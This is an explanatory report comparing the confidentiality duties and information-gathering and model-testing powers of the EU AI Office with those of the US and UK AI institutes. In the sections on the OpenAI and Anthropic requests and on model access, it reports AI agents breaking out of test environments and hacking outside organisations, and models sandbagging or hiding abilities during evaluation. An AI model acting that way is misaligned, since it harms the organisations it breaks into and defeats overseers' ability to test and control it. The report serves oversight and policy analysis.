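# Confidentiality Duties of the EU AI Office Compared with the US and UK AI Institutes

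## The three bodies and the information they seek

Governments that oversee advanced artificial intelligence (AI) need information that the companies building it keep secret. In the European Union, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform a wide range of tasks and go into many products. The United States has a testing centre in its Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the United Kingdom has a government research body, the AI Security Institute (AISI). All three bodies want to know what the newest models can do, how they might fail or help someone do harm, and how well the companies guard them.

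Officials can learn only part of that by using the finished product. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the policy paper that set out the plan for AISI, the UK government observed that most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the companies that made them, and that no outsider could verify the results. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. The documents that would let officials check the results are risky to share. A report on how far a model helps a user break into a computer network could help a government judge how worried to be, but it could also help a criminal choose a model. A detailed account of how a company trained its model could save a rival months of work. So a developer has reason to hold back whatever it does not trust the government to protect, even when it has done nothing wrong.

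The same paper described a lack of clear channels for developers to tell government about their systems, while competition law and concerns about intellectual property limited what firms could tell each other. The UK government suggested that its new institute might serve as a trusted intermediary. How much trust such a body deserves depends a good deal on its legal status, which differs among the three.

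### One regulator and two testing bodies

The European Commission created the AI Office through its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), which took effect on 21 February 2024, some months before EU lawmakers formally adopted the AI Act, the Union's main law on AI. The Office is part of the Commission's Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, the department for digital policy, rather than a separate agency. Its tasks include developing ways to evaluate general-purpose models, investigating possible breaches of the rules and "assisting in the preparation of decisions of the Commission". In law, most of the powers belong to the Commission, and the AI Office exercises them on its behalf.

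The EU AI Office is a regulator. The AI Act places duties on every "provider", meaning a company that develops a model and places it on the EU market. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from early 2025, confirms that these duties apply regardless of the provider's home country, so American developers that sell in Europe answer to the AI Office. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explained that the Office could engage with providers only informally until 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026),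 it clarified the Office's supervisory role and expanded its enforcement powers. Christoph described the unit responsible for the most capable models as small and cited a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

CAISSI has had three names. The US government announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" in federal use, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented as the start of an era of "Super Intelligence". Within two weeks, press reports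 were calling the centre CAISSI, with a second "S". The new term covers AI in general, not only machines more intelligent than people, so the centre's subject has not narrowed.

The centre does not regulate anyone. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's own page, describes it as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing, responsible for making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It is also meant to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", so it differs from the AI Office in outlook as well as in legal role.

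It has become less clear who directs CAISSI. It remains part of NIST, which in December 2026 was inviting comments on draft guidance under the centre's new name. But in October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), described a looser arrangement, in which the White House had asked officials to report informally to one of its offices. Both accounts rest on unnamed officials. The Associated Press also reported that the centre had no permanent director, that the head of NIST was filling in, and that its budget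 was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics quoted in the story feared political pressure on the centre's findings, while others thought that closeness to the president might bring it money and influence. The reporting line also matters to developers because it affects who in government might read what they hand over.

The UK government launched AISI as the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, at the close of an international summit on AI safety. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which began that year as the Foundation Model Taskforce, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the change from "Safety" to "Security" on 14 February 2025. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected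 the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons development, cyberattacks and fraud. In July 2026, the prime minister broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, AISI's original host. The institute was assigned to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and the cabinet, according to the UK government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*.

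The founding paper said that the institute "is not a regulator". The institute would not declare any system safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one, and its research would depend on access that companies had pledged to give. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI still relies on companies' goodwill because it has no legal power to make them share models, and that only legislation could change this.

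All three bodies are units of larger government departments, and none has the independence of a central bank or a data protection authority. The AI Office is formally the furthest from the top, several layers down in the Commission, but it has the advantage of a statute behind it. In 2026, AISI moved to the centre of the British government and, according to press reports, CAISI's staff moved towards the White House.

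### From public summaries to model weights

The information varies widely in how much harm a leak would do, and the AI Act covers the whole range. It requires providers to publish some information and keep other information ready for the AI Office. Providers of models with systemic risk, meaning those capable or influential enough to carry extra duties, must also meet requirements on testing and security. The most sensitive material includes source code and model weights, which the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) (the "procedural regulation") lists among the things the Commission may request access to when it evaluates a model. The table runs from the least sensitive material to the most.

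| Material | Example | What a leak would give away |
|---|---|---|
| Published summaries | The summary of training content that providers must make public | Nothing new |
| Technical documentation | A description of the model's architecture and training process | Design choices that a rival could copy |
| Unpublished test results | Scores showing how far a model helps a user plan a cyberattack | Which model to misuse, and for what |
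| Security arrangements | The controls on who inside the company can copy the model | Where a thief should try first |
| Source code | The programs that train and run the model | Methods for a rival, flaws for an attacker |
| Model weights | The file of numbers that the model learned in training | The model itself |

The order is rough, since a test report that explains how a model got round a laboratory's safety checks could be more dangerous than a good deal of source code. Weights still belong at the bottom of the table for two reasons. First, they are expensive to produce, and anyone who copies them avoids that expense. In its questions and answers, the European Commission put the cost of training a model large enough to count automatically as a systemic risk at tens of millions of euros, on a 2024 estimate. Second, a leak of weights is close to irreversible. The Commission noted that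 when companies release their models openly, users can more easily get round or remove the safeguards. A theft would have the same effect without the developer's consent.

The weights of some models are public. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released its GLM-5.2 model in June 2026 with open weights, which anyone may download, and the US centre published an assessment of it. How sensitive material is depends as much on what the developer has decided to withhold as on the type of material. Some technical documentation is also shared outside the company, because the AI Act requires providers to give part of it to the businesses that build on their models. Those businesses therefore have that part before any official asks for it.

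A government can also learn a lot about a model without possessing it. Evaluators often send the model requests and read its answers through an application programming interface (API), while the weights stay on the developer's machines. The government then holds test results that it produced itself and that the developer may not have seen. These results can be as sensitive as anything in the developer's own files, but rules written only for documents that a company submits would not cover them.

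Governments also have secrets to protect. The UK institute's founding paper argued that only governments can run evaluations on national security questions, because the tests draw on very sensitive knowledge. For example, a good test of whether a model can help build a weapon requires someone who knows how to build one. Under the procedural regulation, the Commission may similarly require a provider to switch off any logging that would record what evaluators do with its model, where this is needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

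### Compelling, keeping and releasing

Suppose a developer has an unpublished report showing that its new model can find serious flaws in banking software. The report raises three independent legal questions: whether a government body can compel the developer to hand it over, what the body must do with it afterwards, and who else can then obtain it.

In Europe the power to compel comes from the AI Act, which is a regulation, meaning that it binds companies and people in every member state directly, without each national parliament having to pass its own version. Article 91 of the Act allows the Commission to demand the banking report. The procedural regulation is an implementing regulation, a narrower act in which the Commission uses a power granted by a parent law to set out how that law will work in practice. The Commission adopted it on 20 July 2026, and it came into force on 10 August,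 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. CAISI and AISI have no comparable power and could obtain the report only if the developer agreed. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported that the US centre has arrangements of this kind with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

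Much of the report that a body receives will probably be a trade secret, which is information that is secret, has value because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to keep it so. (The procedural regulation uses the term "business secret".) Developers therefore have a legal as well as a commercial reason for caution, because a company that gives officials a valuable file without a promise of secrecy may later struggle to show that it took reasonable steps. In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act provides that promise. In the US and the UK, much of the protection comes from non-disclosure contracts, which are enforceable in court and bar named parties from passing on or misusing what they receive. General secrecy law provides a further safeguard.

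Others may also want the report. Members of the public can request government documents under a freedom-of-information law, subject to exemptions for matters such as commercial secrets and national security. Other agencies may ask for a copy. A company that the Commission accuses of breaking the AI Act may also ask, since it has a right, known as access to the file, to see the evidence against it, which can include competitors' papers. A non-disclosure contract gives limited protection against such requests because it binds only the parties to it. For instance, AISI cannot force the developer to produce the banking report, but if the developer chooses to share it, a journalist can then ask the Cabinet Office for a copy. The exemptions in the statute will determine whether it is released, regardless of what the two sides agreed.

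## How the AI Office demands documents and information

The AI Act requires providers to write much of the documentation about their models before the AI Office asks for it. Under Article 91, the Office can request these documents and much other information that nobody has written down yet.

### What a provider must already have on file

In the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act as amended in July 2026, *Article 53* requires providers to draw up technical documentation and keep it up to date. The documentation must describe how the provider trained and tested the model and include the results of its evaluations. Providers send it to the AI Office only on request. The AI Office can also request information on behalf of national authorities, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Providers must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, a public summary of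 training content, and documentation for businesses that build on their model.

Annex XI of the Act sets the minimum content of the technical file. The file must give the model's architecture and number of parameters (chiefly its weights), the main design choices and the reasons for them, where the training data came from and how the provider selected it, and the computing power and energy used in training. For a model with systemic risk, the file must also explain how the provider evaluated the model and describe any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The results in the imaginary banking report from the previous section would belong in this file, but the full report, with its methods and examples, might not.

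A company that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes its weights and architecture, need not keep the technical file unless the model has systemic risk. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), providers generally have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line. Until then, a provider of one of these older models may lawfully have no file to give an official who asks for it.

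Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), providers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. Most of these duties call for action rather than paperwork, but a company can hardly show that it has met them without records, and Article 91 covers documentation drawn up under Article 53 or 55.

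The AI Office also receives documents under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook that providers can use to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories to its safety and security chapter commit to giving the Office, without waiting for a request, a framework for judging and managing systemic risks and a report on each model with systemic risk. The report explains how the company applied the framework and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

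A provider that stays out of the Code has to prove its compliance some other way. As Christoph reported, the Commission's guidelines warn such companies to expect more requests for information and to supply more detail. Meta's decision to stay out therefore makes the AI Office more likely to use Article 91 to get what other companies hand over under the Code, and does not necessarily reduce what Meta has to disclose.

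### What counts as "additional information"

Article 91 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to request the documentation just described, "or any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. This information need not already exist as a document. For example, the Commission can ask how many employees are able to copy a model's weights, and the company must find out and write an answer. The Commission can also ask for records that the Act does not require anyone to create, such as the log of a test that went wrong.

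The Commission can demand only information that is necessary and bears on that provider's own compliance. A general wish to know where the technology is heading would not be enough. Article 91 also applies only to the provider of the model, so the Commission cannot use it to question the cloud company that hosts the model, an outside evaluator or a former employee. They can still volunteer information. The AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for businesses that build on others' models, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU.

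A company cannot refuse a request simply because the answer contains trade secrets, since Article 53 puts them under the confidentiality duties of Article 78. Legal advice is a better ground for withholding information. Madden's *The EU AI Act's disclosure requirements and legal privilege* discusses privilege, which protects communications between lawyers and clients, as a possible exception, but Article 91 has no rule on it. In competition cases, the EU courts protect a company's exchanges with independent outside lawyers but not with its own legal department, and they would probably do the same here. If so, the Commission could demand an in-house lawyer's memo about a safety incident, but not a similar memo from an outside firm.

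### From conversation to formal request

The AI Office treats "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where those talks are not sufficient, according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, an answer on the European Commission's help site. The talks began in 2025, and the Office planned to intensify them after August 2026.

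Under Article 91, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with a provider before it sends a request. The article does not define what happens in the dialogue. In practice, it would give the two sides a chance to work out which records exist and which of them would answer the question. A provider might well prefer that to a request written without knowledge of what records it keeps.

If the Commission goes ahead, its request must state the legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline for the reply, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider can compare each question with the stated purpose and object to any that seem unnecessary.

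Neither the Act nor the procedural regulation fixes the number of days for a reply. When the European Commission sets a time limit, it must weigh the facts and the interests of those concerned, including their ability to present their case. The period starts on the working day after the event that triggers it. A provider that needs longer must request an extension and give reasons before the period ends. The Commission then considers whether the reasons are sufficient and whether the delay would harm its investigation.

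The provider sends its reply digitally with a qualified electronic signature, which EU law treats as equivalent to a handwritten one. The date of receipt is the day the Commission sends an acknowledgement. If a file does not open or contains malware, or if the Commission cannot verify the signature, the reply counts as not received. The Commission must then tell the sender and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem.

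Someone with legal authority to represent the company must supply the information. Lawyers may do so on its behalf, but the company remains fully responsible for what they send, including any omissions. A reply can also put the company at risk if every sentence in it is true but the whole is misleading, for instance if it describes the tests that a model passed in a way that implies there were no others.

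The Commission can do all this before it opens formal proceedings against the provider. A request restarts the period within which the Commission may impose a fine. That period is normally five years from the end of the conduct. If a breach ends on 1 September 2026 and the Commission sends a request about it on 1 March 2027, the deadline for a fine moves from September 2031 to March 2032. Later requests or an invitation to a structured dialogue can move the deadline again, but not past September 2036 unless a court case has suspended the period.

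The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider, but it cannot make the request itself. The panel consists of 60 outside experts, most of them academics, who advise the AI Office and alert it to systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Under the rules in Springlex's *Article 15 Request for assistance of the AI Office*, the panel member in charge of a particular task, known as the rapporteur, makes the application, and at least a third of the members (20 of the 60) must authorise it. The rapporteur must show that the task would be impossible without the information and that the amount and detail requested are no more than the task requires. Members must also give due regard to trade secrets. The Commission "may" then issue the request, but it can decline.

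### Fines for a bad answer, or for none

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of the provider's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million, so a provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Below €500 million, the maximum stays at €15 million, which is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. For a start-up with sales of €10 million, it would exceed a full year's revenue.

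These are upper limits. When setting a fine, the Commission must keep it proportionate and consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, as well as any commitments the provider made under a code of practice. It can impose a fine only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently, so a provider that took reasonable care may avoid a fine for an honest mistake.

The same maximum fine applies whether a provider breaks one of the Act's main rules, ignores a request for information or answers it badly. Christoph, writing in May 2026, gave a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for information failures, but Article 101 contains no such tier. For the provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €200 million on Christoph's figures, compared with €600 million under Article 101. If the fine for withholding documents were much smaller than the fine for the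 breach they revealed, a company might choose to withhold them, and a single maximum reduces that incentive.

Article 101 is weaker against a provider that keeps refusing. In competition cases, the Commission can impose a penalty for each day that a company fails to supply what a formal decision requires. Article 101 refers to a "periodic penalty payment" when it explains how to calculate amounts, but its list of what the Commission may impose contains only fines. The procedural regulation also mentions periodic payments in its rules on time limits, but it does not create a power to order them. A provider facing a daily penalty would therefore have good grounds to contest it.

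Before the Commission fines a provider, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written response. The provider can challenge a fine in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

### The first requests, August 2026

The Commission used its new powers within weeks of acquiring them. Mätzler dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Other reports say 29 August, but that is too late. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that a spokesman had confirmed requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. She posted it over the weekend of 29 and 30 August, according to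 *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (AFP, 2026). The 24th was a Monday, which also fits Virkkunen's statement to Euractiv, a Brussels news site, that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

Accounts differ slightly on which companies received which questions. Nemko Digital, summarising Euractiv's report, described one set on safety and security for selected developers of the most advanced models and another on copyright for more than 30 companies. AFP quoted a spokesman as saying that the questionnaires mostly concerned safety and copyright, but did not separate the recipients into groups. According to Mätzler, the AI Office wrote to providers of general-purpose models and added questions under Article 55 for those whose models have systemic risk, which reconciles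 the two accounts.

On security, the Commission asked for evidence of how each company would prevent people or other AI systems from stealing its models. It also asked what access outside evaluators get, whether the company follows up their safety recommendations, and how it monitors the use of its models after release. Much of this is operational material that a technical file under Annex XI would not contain, so the Commission appears to have requested "additional information" from the start.

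Virkkunen said that some providers received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. A request was therefore not a sign of suspicion, and a provider that received none may have been more forthcoming.

### Whether a "simple" request is optional

Mätzler said the letters were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than that suggested. Regulation 1/2003, which governs EU competition investigations, lets the Commission ask for information by simple request or by formal decision. The Commission cannot fine a company for leaving a simple request unanswered, but it can fine the company for an incorrect or misleading answer. If the Commission asks by formal decision, the company must answer or face a fine, and it can challenge the decision in court.

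Unlike EU competition law, which separates simple requests from requests made by formal decision, Article 91 of the AI Act provides for only one kind of request. The drafters seem to have worked from the competition rule, because the list of what a request must contain closely follows the one for simple requests in Regulation 1/2003. But they attached a different penalty. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that "failed to comply with a request" without first adopting a formal decision.

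So the word has no legal consequence under the AI Act, and a provider that treated the letter as optional would be taking a serious risk. Arguing that the letter's title misled it would be a poor defence, since Article 91 requires the provider to supply the information and Virkkunen had announced the change in advance. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that she said requests for information would "become mandatory" in August 2026.

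The missing distinction creates a difficulty for providers who think a request goes too far, because the Act does not make clear whether they can challenge the request itself in court, as a company can challenge a formal decision in a competition case. A provider could fairly argue that a demand backed by fines must be open to challenge. Otherwise it would have to refuse, wait for the fine and contest that to find out whether the request was lawful.

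### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The best-known requests concern two incidents from the summer of 2026. OpenAI acknowledged in July that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, during security testing. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had "gained unauthorised access" to three outside organisations in tests that should have kept them away from real systems. Foo reported for Reuters on 31 July, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that the Commission was already talking to both companies, two days before it could compel them to answer.

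According to a Euronews report of 14 October, relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the AI Office sent both companies formal requests after judging the documents they had provided voluntarily to be insufficient. Speaking in Dublin that day, Virkkunen confirmed that the Office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, but she named no companies.

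Those are the same topics as in the August letters, so the speech does not establish that a new round of requests had begun. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) does point to one. It dates the requests to October and, citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, says they focused more narrowly on the breaches and whether these affected any organisation based in the EU.

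In November, the news site Rapporteur reported that the Commission had asked both companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised a Commission spokesperson's description of the questions. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, which reaches well beyond the two incidents. A company that can no longer monitor its model properly will struggle to assess the model's risks, as Article 55 requires, so this question is relevant to compliance, though a provider might doubt that it is "necessary" for assessing it.

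By early December, the Commission had replies from both companies. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to open in December or January. Proceedings would be a step towards a possible fine, but they would not give the Commission any new power to ask questions.

### Whether the Act reaches research and testing

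A fine would depend on whether the AI Act applies to the tests in which both breaches happened, a question lawyers were already disputing in October. Article 2(6), in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes models that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on a model before it goes on the market or into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

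On the reading that favours the companies, these provisions mean the Act did not apply to what happened, because the agents broke out during testing. The companies may still have broken other laws. Lawmakers set this limit to support innovation and respect the freedom of science, according to Recital 25, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The European Commission also accepts the general principle, and its *Scope and objectives* treats research and prototyping before release as exempt.

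Article 2(6) is the weaker part of this argument. OpenAI and Anthropic develop models to sell them, so they would have difficulty showing that one of their main models existed for the "sole purpose" of science. The companies would do better to rely on Article 2(8), which requires only that the testing came before the release.

The other reading starts from the provider's duties instead of the moment of the accident. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The AI Act's text offers some support for this view, since a provider must notify the Commission when it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models, and its technical documentation must cover training and testing. According to an article published by Lexis+, the Commission's own questions and answers recognise that some duties relate to the development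 stage. Those duties would make little sense if the exclusion suspended every obligation until release. The incidents also fit the kinds of risk covered, because the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among the large-scale risks that providers have to address.

The companies can answer that a duty to document testing can apply to a model that later goes on sale without making every laboratory accident a breach. They can also argue that a model that never reaches the market may have no provider for the duties to bind.

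Article 2(8) protects testing only before a model is on the market, so it would not help a company whose agents ran on a model that customers could already use. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that a model also counts as placed on the market when its developer offers others a product of its own that includes the model, even if the model is not sold separately.

The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. This exception would help the Commission, but it fits the agents' escapes poorly, even though they broke into real organisations. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment. That definition assumes a planned trial, and neither company intended its agents to leave the test environment.

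The companies seem to have the stronger argument when an unreleased model is considered on its own. The Commission has a stronger case if it asks what the incidents reveal about models already on sale. Article 55 requires a provider to protect those models and their infrastructure, and a company whose test environment failed to contain an agent may have similar weaknesses elsewhere.

The dispute matters more for any fine than for the requests. OpenAI and Anthropic both have other models on the EU market, so the Commission can ask them for whatever it needs to assess their compliance. It also cannot tell whether the exclusion applies until it knows which models were involved and whether they were already on sale. A provider could still refuse to answer questions about a test it considered wholly exempt. Both companies chose to reply, so the courts have not yet had to decide whether such a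 refusal would be lawful.

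## How the AI Office gains access to a model

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office test a model itself. This matters because a company's written answers can only cover what the company knows about its own model. OpenAI and Anthropic presumably thought their test environments were secure until agents broke out of them, and they would probably have given a reassuring reply to a questionnaire sent a week earlier.

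### When the Office may test

Article 92 of the AI Act gives the AI Office two grounds for evaluating a general-purpose model. The Office may test any such model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also test a model with systemic risk to investigate EU-wide risks, without first requesting documents. The Act mentions a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the scientific panel, as a likely trigger for a risk investigation, but the Office can also investigate without one. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about models escaping control and how far people can still monitor them, according to the European Commission.

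In the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, Constantin relayed that the Office had found the companies' voluntary documents inadequate. But those documents were not responses to Article 91 requests, so the Office had to send formal requests, and find the answers inadequate, before it could test for compliance. To test sooner, it would have had to rely on systemic risk. Agents that break into other organisations' computers do seem to pose such a risk.

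In either case the Office must first consult the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state. The Board cannot veto a test, but its members may learn that one is planned before the provider does.

A request for access must state reasons and give the same particulars as a request for information, such as its purpose and deadline. Under the European Commission's procedural regulation, the request takes the form of a decision, which must also specify the technical means and conditions of access and the parts of the model covered. The decision can set a minimum speed and capacity, so a provider cannot comply by offering a connection so slow that the tests would take months. The provider also may not leave in place constraints that "materially impede" the work, which presumably include the automatic bans that many AI services impose on users who repeatedly ask about nerve agents.

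Before requesting access, the Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about the provider's internal testing and safeguards. BSA (2026), a software industry group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked the Commission to make this step compulsory. CCIA Europe (2026), which represents computer, communications and internet companies, wanted access to the model to be a last resort. The Commission accepted neither proposal, although the condition on compliance tests partly achieves what CCIA Europe wanted.

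Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to request measures to reduce systemic risk if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The Commission can also request that a provider restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it.

### How far into the model the testers may go

Article 92 mentions access through APIs "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Article 2 of the procedural regulation gives a longer list but does not define the items, so the descriptions below use their ordinary technical meanings.

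| Form of access | What a tester could do with it |
|---|---|
| API | Send requests and read the answers, much as a paying customer does |
| Internal access | Use the model as staff do, perhaps including versions that customers never see |
| Source code | Read the programs that train and run the model |
| Model weights | Examine the model itself, or retrain it for a test |
| Hosting infrastructure | Inspect the computers that run the model and how the company guards them |
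| System state | See and change what the running system holds in memory during a session |

The Commission's access "may include but is not limited to" every level that the provider gives its own employees. If only three engineers at a company can access the weights, the Commission can ask for the same access, and in principle for more.

The best argument for giving testers access to a model's internal workings is that the model may behave differently during testing. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) cites an early test of OpenAI's o3 model by METR, an independent evaluator. METR warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance) and that it lacked information needed to interpret the results. Through an API, a model that cannot design a cyberattack can look the same as one that is hiding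 the ability. Testers who can examine the model's internal workings have at least some chance of telling the two apart.

Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, also wanted an explicit right to test versions of models without their safety measures. These versions show what a model could do for someone who bypassed its safeguards. The Commission did not add that right, but employee-level access would probably include these versions wherever the provider's staff use them. A provider might argue that a version it never released is not the model under evaluation.

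BSA argued that access to weights gives a regulator far more than it needs, including the ability to adapt the model for other uses. It said controlled API access or a secure environment on the developer's side would be enough. It also wanted testers to be able to inspect the system state but not modify it, because a change might affect a live service. The Commission kept the powers to access weights and to modify the system state. Testers could avoid affecting customers by working on a separate copy of the system, but the regulation does not require this.

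Both industry groups said the draft went beyond Article 92, and an implementing regulation cannot create powers that its parent law does not contain. This argument looks weak when applied to weights, because Article 92 grants access to "the general-purpose AI model", and a model consists mostly of its weights.

The objection is stronger for hosting infrastructure. As BSA pointed out, many providers run their models on rented cloud computers and may have no right to give officials access, while a model with open weights may run on thousands of machines that its developer has never seen. The duty to give access falls on the provider, and the regulation has no procedure for approaching the cloud company directly. But it requires providers to remove "technical or other constraints", so the Commission might expect a provider to renegotiate a hosting contract that prevented access.

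Access must also be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". BSA had asked for the stricter standard of "necessary and proportionate". A provider could still fairly object if the Commission demanded source code just to test how a chatbot answers questions about poisons.

### Testing with the logs switched off

AI companies normally log activity on their systems, but the Commission can order a provider to switch off logging of an evaluation if necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality.

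One reason to keep the testers' questions secret is that a provider that could read them might adjust the model to give better answers, as Uuk warned, and the Commission could not safely reuse them. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a notice inviting bids for technical help with AI safety, calls for contractors to build evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission". Questions about weapons may also be dangerous to disclose.

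This secrecy leaves the provider with no record of what the testers saw. If part of its source code turned up at a rival after an evaluation, logs would let the company check whether a tester had opened the file. Without them, it can neither accuse the testers nor rule them out, and innocent testers have one less way to clear themselves. BSA objected that a provider could not verify that testers had used their access only for the stated purpose.

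CCIA Europe saw a conflict with Article 55, which requires providers to secure models with systemic risk. The same logs record the actions of testers and intruders. Without them, someone who stole a tester's password during an evaluation could be very hard to detect.

The Commission partly softened its rule on logging. The draft allowed it to make providers "disable and remove" logging measures, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, while the final text only mentions disabling them. The limit to what is "necessary" could also allow a compromise in which a provider stops recording questions and answers but keeps a record of who connected, when, and how much data left its network. BSA suggested agreeing a logging protocol jointly, which the final text permits but does not require.

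It would have been better if the regulation had required the Commission to keep its own log, sealed unless someone suspected a leak. That would have protected the test from the provider and still left evidence if something went wrong.

### Who may test on the Commission's behalf

The Commission can test a model with its own staff or appoint independent experts to do it. It may find experts through an open call and keep a standing list of those who qualify. It may also hire them through public procurement or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. The Commission kept this last option despite opposition from CCIA Europe, which argued that the panel's main job is to warn of systemic risks, so a member might end up testing a model the panel had warned about.

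Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the expert has carried out evaluations for it. It must also consider the expert's contracts with that or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. None of these links automatically disqualifies an expert, so someone who finished a job for the provider eight months ago could still be appointed.

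Twelve months is short by the standards of other EU bodies. Uuk compared it with the rules at two agencies. The European Medicines Agency bars experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years, and experts at the European Food Safety Authority declare interests from the previous five years. But few people know how to test the most capable models, and many of those who do have worked for the companies that build them. Uuk therefore proposed letting people come straight from industry until August 2028 and applying stricter rules after that.

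An expert's next job may matter more for confidentiality than their last one. A tester who has studied one company's training methods and then joins its rival takes that knowledge along, even without copying any files. Uuk recommended banning experts from working for providers for 12 months after an appointment, mainly to stop them from going easy on a future employer. The ban would also have made such leaks less likely. The final regulation requires independence only "throughout the period of appointment".

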